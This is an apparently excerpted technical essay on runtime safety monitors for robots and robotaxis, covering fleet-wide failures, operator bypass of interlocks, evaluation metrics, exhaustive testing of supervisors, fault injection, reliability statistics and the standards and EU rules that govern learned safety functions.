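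Outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. But Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies questioned in a Senate inquiry disclosed how often these agents intervene.

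### The same fault everywhere at once

Robots with identical software tend to fail together. Suppose each of 300 robots is stopped 1% of the time. If their faults are independent, about three are stopped at any moment, and it is practically impossible for 30 to be stopped at once. If a shared cause stops all of them at once, the average is still three, but the fleet spends 1% of its time with all 300 robots blocking the way. A test of one robot would show the same 1% downtime in both cases.

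On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis of the Chinese company Baidu stopped at about the same time in Wuhan. They did not pull over, and some stood in the middle lanes of ring roads, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, reports that some passengers were trapped for up to two hours and that China later suspended new permits for self-driving cars nationwide. According to Reuters (2026), police blamed a "system failure" the day after the stoppage, but its cause was still under investigation, so it is not clear whether a gate was involved.

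A shared mistake can also make several cars keep driving when they should stop. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymos drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after this and another incident the next day. Waymo said the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

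### Remedies for a fleet

After the power cut, Waymo changed how its cars treat dark signals by adding a way to mark an area as blacked out. A manager told the city that cars in such an area "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a system for deciding which problems staff should handle first.

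These changes address the cause that Waymo identified, but they also remove a human check when intersections are most chaotic. Police directed traffic at some intersections that day, and a car that treats such an intersection as a four-way stop may drive against an officer's signals. The car still has to distinguish the different situations that the label "dark signal" covers.

An early alert helps a great deal in the invented example, because only about 35 cars are waiting after ten minutes, compared with 111 after an hour. The company could then call in more staff and stop sending cars into the area. It could also let cars share confirmations that a signal is out. Suppose the 300 cars use 100 dark intersections, and each confirmation counts for every car at that intersection for the next 20 minutes. On average, each intersection then needs a new confirmation about every 31 minutes, so the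 fleet sends about three requests a minute instead of nine. Cars can't share answers about whether the way is clear, because that changes every second.

The waiting state also needs an exit for when nobody answers. The car could leave the intersection by a route it considers safe and park. If it simply drove on after a minute, the confirmation would be pointless. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that a pause in a live traffic lane isn't an acceptable fallback if a human driver wouldn't stop there. He also argues that when robotaxis block one another, a company may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if its system treats each car as independent.

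Gradual updates limit another kind of shared failure. If a company installs new software on ten robots and waits a week before updating the rest, a fault that appears within that week stops ten robots instead of 300. Gradual updates don't help with a power cut, which affects robots running old and new software alike. To prepare for one, companies need drills in which many robots request help at once and some of the staff or the network is unavailable.

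California has since made some of these remedies compulsory. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires companies to respond to calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. When local officials close off an emergency area, companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. A car that can't move until a remote employee answers may be unable to obey, so the rule gives companies a reason to let cars leave without waiting for one. Companies must also report immobilised vehicles, and the DMV may limit fleet sizes. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

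Another state regulator examined the company's emergency procedures but did not test whether they work. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that its staff asked how Waymo protects riders during major disruptions, found that the answer addressed the question, and approved an expansion of the service in August. San Diego's transit agency had protested, citing the power cut, but the staff ruled the protest out of scope because the DMV is responsible for whether the cars drive safely on public roads.

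In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again because of flooding. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes cars that stopped at flooded streets and blocked intersections. Marking a blackout area doesn't help a car facing deep water. Driving on isn't a safe default either. In May, the company had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio.

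### When people switch the gate off

People who work with a machine every day often find ways around its false stops. In a 2006 report on the manipulation of protective devices, Germany's statutory accident insurers estimated that operators bypassed about 37% of the devices on metalworking machines, some permanently and some only for certain jobs. The estimate comes from a survey, and a fixed guard on a lathe differs from a learned risk score, but operators have the same motive to bypass either one if it keeps interrupting work they consider safe.

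In the warehouse, a worker might tape a picture of an empty aisle over the camera, or a manager might raise the threshold from 0.7 to 0.95 during a busy week. If the gate detects 99% of hazards but workers switch it off for a third of each shift, it detects only 66% overall, assuming hazards are spread evenly over the shift. A gate that detects 90% would protect people better if it made so few false stops that nobody bypassed it.

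Workers also bypass the gate when the state machine lacks a state they need. If a technician has to watch the arm move from close up to adjust it, but the robot stops whenever someone is near, the technician can do the job only by disabling the gate. The designer can provide a maintenance state in which the arm moves very slowly, and only while the technician holds down a switch. Under ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks on machine guards, designers should consider why operators would want to defeat an interlock and reduce that motive. Managers should also record every bypass and look for its cause. If workers keep switching off the gate in the same aisle, the cause may be the lighting or the threshold.

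### Why keep a fixed list at all

Engineers could avoid many of these problems by replacing the list with a model trained to choose a suitable response to any situation. In the fire, such a model might move the robot out of the way even though nobody had thought of a state for that. It might also drive the robot into the crowd, and engineers could not discover this in advance by reading a table.

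A fixed list lets engineers find errors on paper, such as the dead end after a camera failure. After an accident, investigators can work out which transition occurred and which guard allowed it, as the NTSB did in Tempe. Once the company finds a faulty rule, it can change that rule and check what else depends on it. Waymo could trace its stopped cars to requests for confirmation and change when cars make them. If a single learned model had made the cars wait, Waymo would have had to retrain it and then retest its behavior in all other situations.

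A designer can keep much of this advantage and still allow more flexible responses. For the fire, the warehouse robot could have a CLEAR THE WAY state, in which a learned planner chooses the path to the side of the aisle. The state would limit the robot to 0.3 m/s and require a laser scanner to confirm the space ahead is free. Engineers can review those limits without predicting the path. They still have to decide when the robot may enter this state, because a false fire alarm would now make every robot in the warehouse move at once.

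## Showing that the gate is good enough

Before a company lets the warehouse robot drive among people, it needs evidence that the gate prevents injuries and that the robot can still do its job. Accuracy on a test set is weak evidence of either. A model that classifies 99% of images correctly may make its mistakes on the few images that matter, or recognise a person a second too late. It may also misclassify single frames harmlessly, because the next frame comes in time. The designer therefore has to compare what happens to people, and how well the robot does its job, with and without the gate.

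### Harm prevented, harm remaining and work lost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures for this comparison. They score what happens after each output of the perception model, once for safety and once for progress with the task. Let $S$ and $M$ be the averages of these two scores over all test situations, for a robot without a monitor ("none"), with one ("gate"), and with perception that never makes a mistake ("perfect"). Then

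$$\text{safety gain} = S_{\text{gate}} - S_{\text{none}},$$

$$\text{residual hazard} = S_{\text{perfect}} - S_{\text{gate}},$$

$$\text{availability cost} = M_{\text{none}} - M_{\text{gate}}.$$

Safety gain is the harm that the monitor prevents, residual hazard is the harm that perception errors still cause, and availability cost is the work lost because of the monitor. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total harm that perception errors would cause without a monitor.

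The table applies these measures to the warehouse robot, using invented numbers for 10,000 simulated hours. It counts collisions with people to measure safety and completed trips to measure work.

| | Collisions | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Trips | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 50 | 0 | 48 | 200,000 | 0 |
| Gate stops above 0.7 | 12 | 38 | 10 | 192,000 | 8,000 |
| Gate stops above 0.5 | 9 | 41 | 7 | 164,000 | 36,000 |
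| Perfect perception | 2 | – | – | 199,000 | – |

Two collisions remain even with perfect perception, because some people step out too close for any robot to stop. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 reduces collisions from 12 to 9 but loses 28,000 more trips, or about 9,300 for each collision prevented. A designer might look for a way to prevent those three that loses fewer trips, such as slowing down at blind corners. The difference could also be chance. Running both thresholds through the same simulated situations makes the comparison fairer, because the designer can then check which collisions the lower threshold prevented.

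Guerin and colleagues show how misleading the usual scores can be. In a driving simulator, an emergency braking system used a neural network to detect a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. A monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if detected objects appeared too suddenly to be plausible. The team ran the scene 53 times with 12 kinds of image fault, such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels.

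The monitor looked good when judged by the network's errors, but much worse when judged by what happened to the car and the pedestrian. It caught about three quarters of the frames in which the network was wrong and fired needlessly in only 6.5% of all frames. Without the monitor, 15% of the runs ended in an accident. The monitor prevented half of these accidents, but it also reduced the car's driving time by 80%.

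The loss is so large because one alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. If each of a run's 220 frames had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the car would drive for about 88 frames on average. A robot that resumes by itself would lose less. But the simulated car stopped instantly when it braked, so the safety gain looks larger than it would with real brakes.

A monitor can make a robot less safe. In another test, a drone had to choose an emergency landing site, and a monitor could reject the sites that the drone's vision model proposed. If it rejected them all, the drone opened its parachute wherever it was. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when scored by the bad sites it rejected, but only about a third when scored by where the drone would have come down. In some cases it made the landing less safe, because it rejected a good site and the alternative was worse.

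### Was the alarm worth acting on?

These totals don't show which alarms were useful. In a simulator, researchers can find out by returning to the same moment and trying something else, as Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) did in *RESCUE*.

They ran two vision-language-action policies, OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_{0.5}$, 1,562 times on simulated tabletop tasks, and 262 runs failed. Every 8 or 10 steps, their program saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy. It later restored these states and let the robot either carry on or first perform a fixed recovery routine, in which the arm froze, put down what it was holding if necessary, and drew back. This gave 128,340 alternative endings. To check the method, they replayed 3,000 saved states and reproduced the original movements exactly each time.

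The team called a state recoverable if the robot would complete the task from there at least half the time. In the main test with OpenVLA-OFT, the policy failed on 66 of 481 tasks.

| Response | Failed runs with a recoverable state |
|---|---|
| Carry on | 14 of 66 |
| Recovery routine | 33 of 66 |
| Either of the two | 34 of 66 |
| Neither | 32 of 66 |

So in almost half of the failed runs, these two responses could not have rescued the attempt even if a correct alarm had come at the best possible moment. In the others, the last recoverable state typically came at about step 64 of 220, but a simple monitor that raises an alarm when the arm has hardly moved for some time did so at step 133 on average. The recovery routine also sometimes did harm. When the team weakened the policy by adding noise to its movements, the routine reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 out of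 51 in one test and from 51 to 41 out of 87 in another.

If an attempt can't be rescued, the robot can still save time by giving up and starting again. The team counted each reset of the scene as one unit and the time for a typical successful run as 0.1 units. The simple monitor detected 88% of the failures, and each detection saved 87 steps, or about 0.09 units. A false alarm wasted about 1.24 units, mostly because of the reset, so one false alarm cancelled the savings from about 14 detected failures. In 1,000 attempts, the monitor would save about 11 units and waste about 78 on false alarms.

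The monitor would have broken even only if it had raised false alarms in at most 1.0% of successful runs. It raised them in 7.3%, although the team had chosen the threshold to give 5%. Even an ideal detector that recognised every failure at the first step would have needed a false-alarm rate of about 3% or less. The team compared real monitors with never intervening in 15 combinations of monitor and test condition, and the monitor did not clearly reduce the cost in any of them. Yet five common measures of detection and timing gave results in the monitors' favour in 61 of 75 cases. The result depends on how often the policy fails. With a weakened policy that failed in 34% of runs, one monitor did reduce the cost slightly.

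The common measures were so favourable partly because every failed run in this study lasted until the time limit, so a score that only counted steps could separate failures from successes perfectly by the end. When the team compared runs only over an early period, the simple monitor's probability of ranking a failed run above a successful one fell from 0.98 to 0.64. Anyone who tests a monitor on complete recordings should check whether counting steps would work just as well.

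*RESCUE* measures lost time but not injuries, and its simulated robots had no people around them. Suppose one in 1,000 of the detected failures would have injured someone if the robot had carried on, and an injury is as bad as 1,000 resets. If the alarms came in time, they would prevent harm worth about 121 units per 1,000 attempts, more than the net loss of 67. A monitor may therefore be worth using when a robot works beside a person, even if it isn't when the robot works alone.

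The warehouse designer can use the same method to sort real stops into needed and needless ones. A simulator rebuilds the scene from the robot's recordings and runs it once with the stop and once without. Because the person might or might not have stepped aside, the designer has to simulate several plausible reactions and report how often each leads to contact.

### Testing every transition

Engineers can test the state machine much more completely than the camera model. *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* (Gleirscher and Peleska, 2021) describes how to do this, using the welding cell from Gleirscher's earlier work as an example. A model checker has verified the state machine's design, but the robot runs code that another tool generated from that design, and that tool may have introduced errors.

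Their method derives a reference machine from the verified design, then derives tests from that machine. Inputs that satisfy exactly the same guards form one class, and the tests need only one example from each class. For the warehouse robot, scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 would cover the three ranges. An algorithm called the H-Method then produces sequences of inputs, because one input is often not enough to reveal an error. For instance, STOP and WAIT FOR RESET both hold the robot still, so a test that distinguishes them must include a low score afterwards to show whether the robot sets off again.

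The set of tests is complete, meaning that any wrong program fails at least one of them. This holds only if the program has as many states as the reference machine and its guards are correct translations of the originals. If a programmer typed a threshold of 0.75 instead of 0.7, tests with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 would all still pass. Gleirscher and Peleska therefore check both conditions by analysing the code. An engineer can also add tests just below and above each threshold.

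To check whether the test equipment hides errors, a program plants small mistakes in the code. Each altered version must fail at least one test unless it behaves exactly like the original. The paper describes work in progress, but it offers a finite set of tests that amounts to a proof, which is rare in this field.

The proof shows only that the code matches the reference machine. If the reference machine contains the dead end that traps the warehouse robot after a camera failure, code that matches it will contain the dead end too. Like model checking, the tests take the scores as given, so they don't evaluate the camera model.

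### Breaking things on purpose

The designer needs to test the camera model with real hazards and deliberate faults. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) is an early step towards this, using artificial faults to build a monitor as well as to test it.

The researchers started with a neural network that reads speed-limit signs and is 98% accurate on clear images. They combined five strengths of blur with five of haze to make 25 versions of a set of 4,110 images, and measured the network's accuracy on each version. They labelled a version as suitable for normal driving if accuracy was at least 70%, for driving with a limited top speed if it was between 40% and 70%, and for stopping or handing over to a person if it was below 40%. A second network then learned to assign single images to these three modes and chose the right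 one 92% of the time.

The method ties the modes to how often the sign reader is wrong, which a designer can measure. But the thresholds in the example are lax, since a car in normal mode might misread three signs in ten. The 92% is also less impressive than it sounds, because versions of the same photograph could appear in both the training and the test data, and because 15 of the 25 image sets belonged to normal driving, so a monitor that always chose normal mode would have been right 60% of the time. The monitor might do worse with a new kind of fault, such as a single large raindrop on the lens. Vardal and colleagues describe their experiments as initial.

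*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) observes that methods for monitoring learned components come from separate research communities, each of which covers only part of the risk. A designer who borrows one community's tests will therefore miss the faults that another community studies. It is better to start from the robot and ask what could go wrong between the scene and the motors. For the warehouse robot, the list should include at least these faults:

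| Fault | How to create it | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred camera | Smear grease on the lens, a little more each time | Slow down before the model begins to miss people |
| Frozen camera | Keep sending one image with new time stamps | Recognise the repeated image and stop |
| Late score | Delay every score while still delivering ten a second | Slow down, then stop, as the images get older |
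| Flickering label | Make the label of a moving dummy alternate between "person" and "object" | Keep the dummy's past positions and slow down |
| Unseen object | Move a dummy behind a large sheet of cardboard | Slow down because the scene is unfamiliar |
| Lost network | Switch off the router while several robots are waiting for a reset | Stay still, and let staff free it by hand |

The designer should test each fault in every state and during transitions. They should also test pairs of faults, of which six faults make 15. The test should measure how far from the dummy the robot stopped, because an alarm in the log doesn't prove that it stopped in time. The designer should also run the same faults in an empty aisle to count false stops.

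### Three million hours

If the robot has driven for $n$ hours without a dangerous failure, how rare can the company say such failures are? Suppose they occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability of seeing none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. A rate that would give a clean record only 5% of the time satisfies

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

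If a robot runs for $n$ hours without a dangerous failure, the company can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below $3/n$ per hour. After 1,000 such hours, it can claim fewer than one dangerous failure in about 330 hours. To claim fewer than one in a million hours, it needs 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, which would take one robot running day and night about 342 years, or 100 robots nearly three and a half. If a single dangerous failure occurs during the test, the total rises to about 4.7 million hours. Cruise estimated that its fault would recur once in 10 to 100 million miles. Even if the fault recurred once in 10 million miles, it would take 30 million miles without a recurrence to rule out a fault that frequent.

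The hours must also resemble those in which people will rely on the gate. A night of driving through an empty warehouse adds to $n$ but hardly tests the gate. The record applies only to the software that produced it. Guerin and colleagues stress that their measures are valid for one perception model in one setting. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, suggest that further training of a neural network could make its monitor less effective, for example by removing the mistakes that the monitor could detect and leaving the ones it couldn't. The designer therefore has to test the network and its monitor together again after an update.

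Causing faults deliberately can shorten the testing. Suppose the camera freezes once in 1,000 hours, and the designer freezes it 3,000 times in tests without a single dangerous result. The same rule then puts the chance of a dangerous result below 3/3,000, or 0.1%, each time the camera freezes. Camera freezes would therefore lead to a dangerous result less than once in a million hours, an estimate based on tests that a team can complete in weeks. But the calculation needs a reliable figure for how often cameras freeze, and it covers only that one fault. The true rate of dangerous results may be higher because the estimate leaves out any cause that nobody listed.

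One dangerous failure in a million hours is a common benchmark in machine safety. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, sorts safety functions into performance levels from a to e. Level d means an average of one dangerous failure every one million to ten million hours. Engineers calculate this rate from the failure rates of switches, relays and processors, taking account of redundancy and self-tests, instead of waiting for failures. They also follow prescribed methods when they write the software.

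A learned model doesn't fit this calculation. Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues explain in *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence* (2021) that engineers have so far attributed random failures only to hardware and treated software failures as systematic errors that careful development can prevent. They think this division doesn't hold for most machine learning. A camera model can miss one worker in a hundred even when no part is broken and the code has no errors.

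By a simple estimate, such a model falls far short of level d. If someone is in the warehouse robot's path ten times an hour and the model misses 1% of these people, it fails dangerously once every ten hours on average, which is 100,000 times the highest rate that level d allows. To meet that limit, the model would have to miss fewer than one person in ten million. The monitors for vision-language-action policies often missed a tenth of the failures or more.

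### What standards and laws require

ISO 10218, the robot standard whose second part contains the separation distance, also requires each safety function to meet a stated level of reliability. If a risk score alone determines when the robot stops for a person, the score is part of a safety function, and the designer has to show that it is reliable enough.

Standards bodies are still working out how to show that a gate is good enough. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI published in 2024, describes methods but sets no requirements. Its successor, the technical specification TS 22440, is meant to set requirements. In interviews for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), practitioners called safety standards mostly unsuitable for developing machine-learning models, so companies often ensure safety with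 conventional monitors. But the interviewees didn't want to rely on the monitor alone, and one said that safety has to come from the model and the monitor together.

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety consultancy. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists the products that an independent body must assess before they go on sale. These include safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function, if their behaviour is at least partly "self-evolving".

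The scope of "self-evolving" is less clear. ILeSiA seems to fit, since it learns from every answer its supervisor gives. The warehouse robot's camera model doesn't change after training, but the consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) argues that such models count too, because their unpredictability comes from the training, whether or not they keep learning. This is one firm's interpretation and isn't binding, but a manufacturer that assumes the opposite takes a risk.

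The EU's AI Act originally added a second set of duties for machinery with AI in its safety functions. An amending law of 8 July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a different section of the Act's list of products, so the Act's technical duties for high-risk AI no longer apply to it directly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230: what the Digital Omnibus on AI changes* explains this move, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the law's changes in the Act's text.

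The duties are due to return because the European Commission must write the high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation itself, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the new law. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 for AI systems that the Act still covers directly.

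Manufacturers who want to sell a learned safety function in 2027 therefore can't wait for detailed instructions. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that they must assess the risks even before harmonised standards exist. They have to use current technical standards and, to avoid liability, take account of the state of science and technology. For a learned gate, that assessment would have to address the evidence discussed above, including the gap between a 1% miss rate and one failure in a million hours.

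### A monitor that may only add caution

Most designers avoid that gap by putting the learned monitor beside a conventional certified sensor, such as a safety laser scanner. The monitor may slow or stop the robot, but it may not override the scanner. If the scanner permits a speed $v_{\text{scanner}}$ and the risk score permits $v_{\text{score}}$, the robot may drive at

$$v = \min(v_{\text{scanner}},\, v_{\text{score}}).$$

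If the model wrongly gives a score of 0.001, the scanner still stops the robot. As long as stopping is safe and the model can't delay the scanner's signal, the safety argument for the scanner holds whatever the score is. The company then has to prove the very low failure rate only for the scanner, and the scanner's manufacturer has already done most of that work.

Mattiuzzo and colleagues, who work for two German occupational-safety bodies, made the same distinction under the old directive. One of their examples is a driverless transport vehicle that shares an area with people and learns to navigate better as it works. They consider it acceptable if conventional sensors and a conventionally programmed speed limit prevent collisions. They consider it unacceptable if the vehicle also learns how to adjust its speed for safety by a method nobody can interpret, because there is no proven way to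 assess the risk.

They would accept the second vehicle if its developers could build the software with a recognised method, someone could check its reliability, the whole function reached its required level, and a check after each learning step confirmed that it stayed within its limits. They wrote before the EU adopted the new regulation, which provides for an independent assessment of such components, but an assessor needs the same evidence.

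They also point out that a learned component can weaken a certified one without changing it. The risk assessment relies on an assumed limit on how often people and machines will trigger a safety function. Suppose the scanner fails to respond once in a million times. If it has to stop the robot five times an hour, it fails once in 200,000 hours. If a learned planner learns to save time by driving fast around corners and leaving the braking to the scanner, the scanner may have to act 50 times an hour, and it then fails once in 20,000 hours. The designer should therefore record how often the scanner intervenes and investigate if the number rises after an update.

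*AI-Driven Safety Systems* (Di Paco, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype of this kind, built around a lathe and a small robot arm. Cameras check whether the machine's guards are in place, and radio tags in the operators' clothing show where people are. A program with fixed rules combines the signals and can stop the machines, for example when the lathe is running automatically with its door open. The lathe's ordinary safety functions stay in place. The program must also keep sending a signal that it is ready, so that a crash can't be mistaken for an all-clear. The machines stop if this signal breaks off or if its two copies differ.

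The AI supervisor does more than add caution, because the arm may work in its collaborative mode, close to people, only while the supervisor is active. This is sensible if the ordinary safety functions would make that mode safe without the supervisor. If they wouldn't, people near the arm depend on the supervisor, and it needs its own performance level, which Di Paco and colleagues acknowledge is difficult to determine. A reviewer can check for this dependence by asking whether the company would still allow the mode if the supervisor never raised an alarm.

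When the monitor really does only add caution, the company needs much less evidence about it. It has to show that the monitor prevents enough harm to justify the lost work, and a few hundred tests may be enough for that. Suppose the designer stages 100 hazards that the scanner can't detect, such as a worker leaning into the aisle from a ladder above the scanner's beam, and the camera model catches 90. The designer can then be 95% confident that the model would catch at least about 84% of such hazards. That rate is too low to support a claim to level d, but the model is still a valuable addition to a robot that would otherwise catch none of them.

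This design loses some of the learned model's benefits. The robot can't use the model to work faster. If the scanner detects someone behind a glass wall, the robot slows down even though the model correctly recognises the glass. The false stops from the two monitors also add up. The company can't rely on the model to protect the worker on the ladder, either. It has to show in its risk assessment that the hazard is acceptable without the model, or provide another certified protection, such as a rule and a barrier that keep ladders out of the aisle while the robot is running.

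The formula also assumes that a lower speed is always safer. For a robot that balances, or a car with a truck close behind it, a wrongly high score can cause an accident that the certified sensor would not have caused. A humanoid carrying a load down stairs may fall if the learned monitor makes it stop mid-step. Its designer has to show that the monitor will not do this, which is as hard as showing that the monitor never misses a person.
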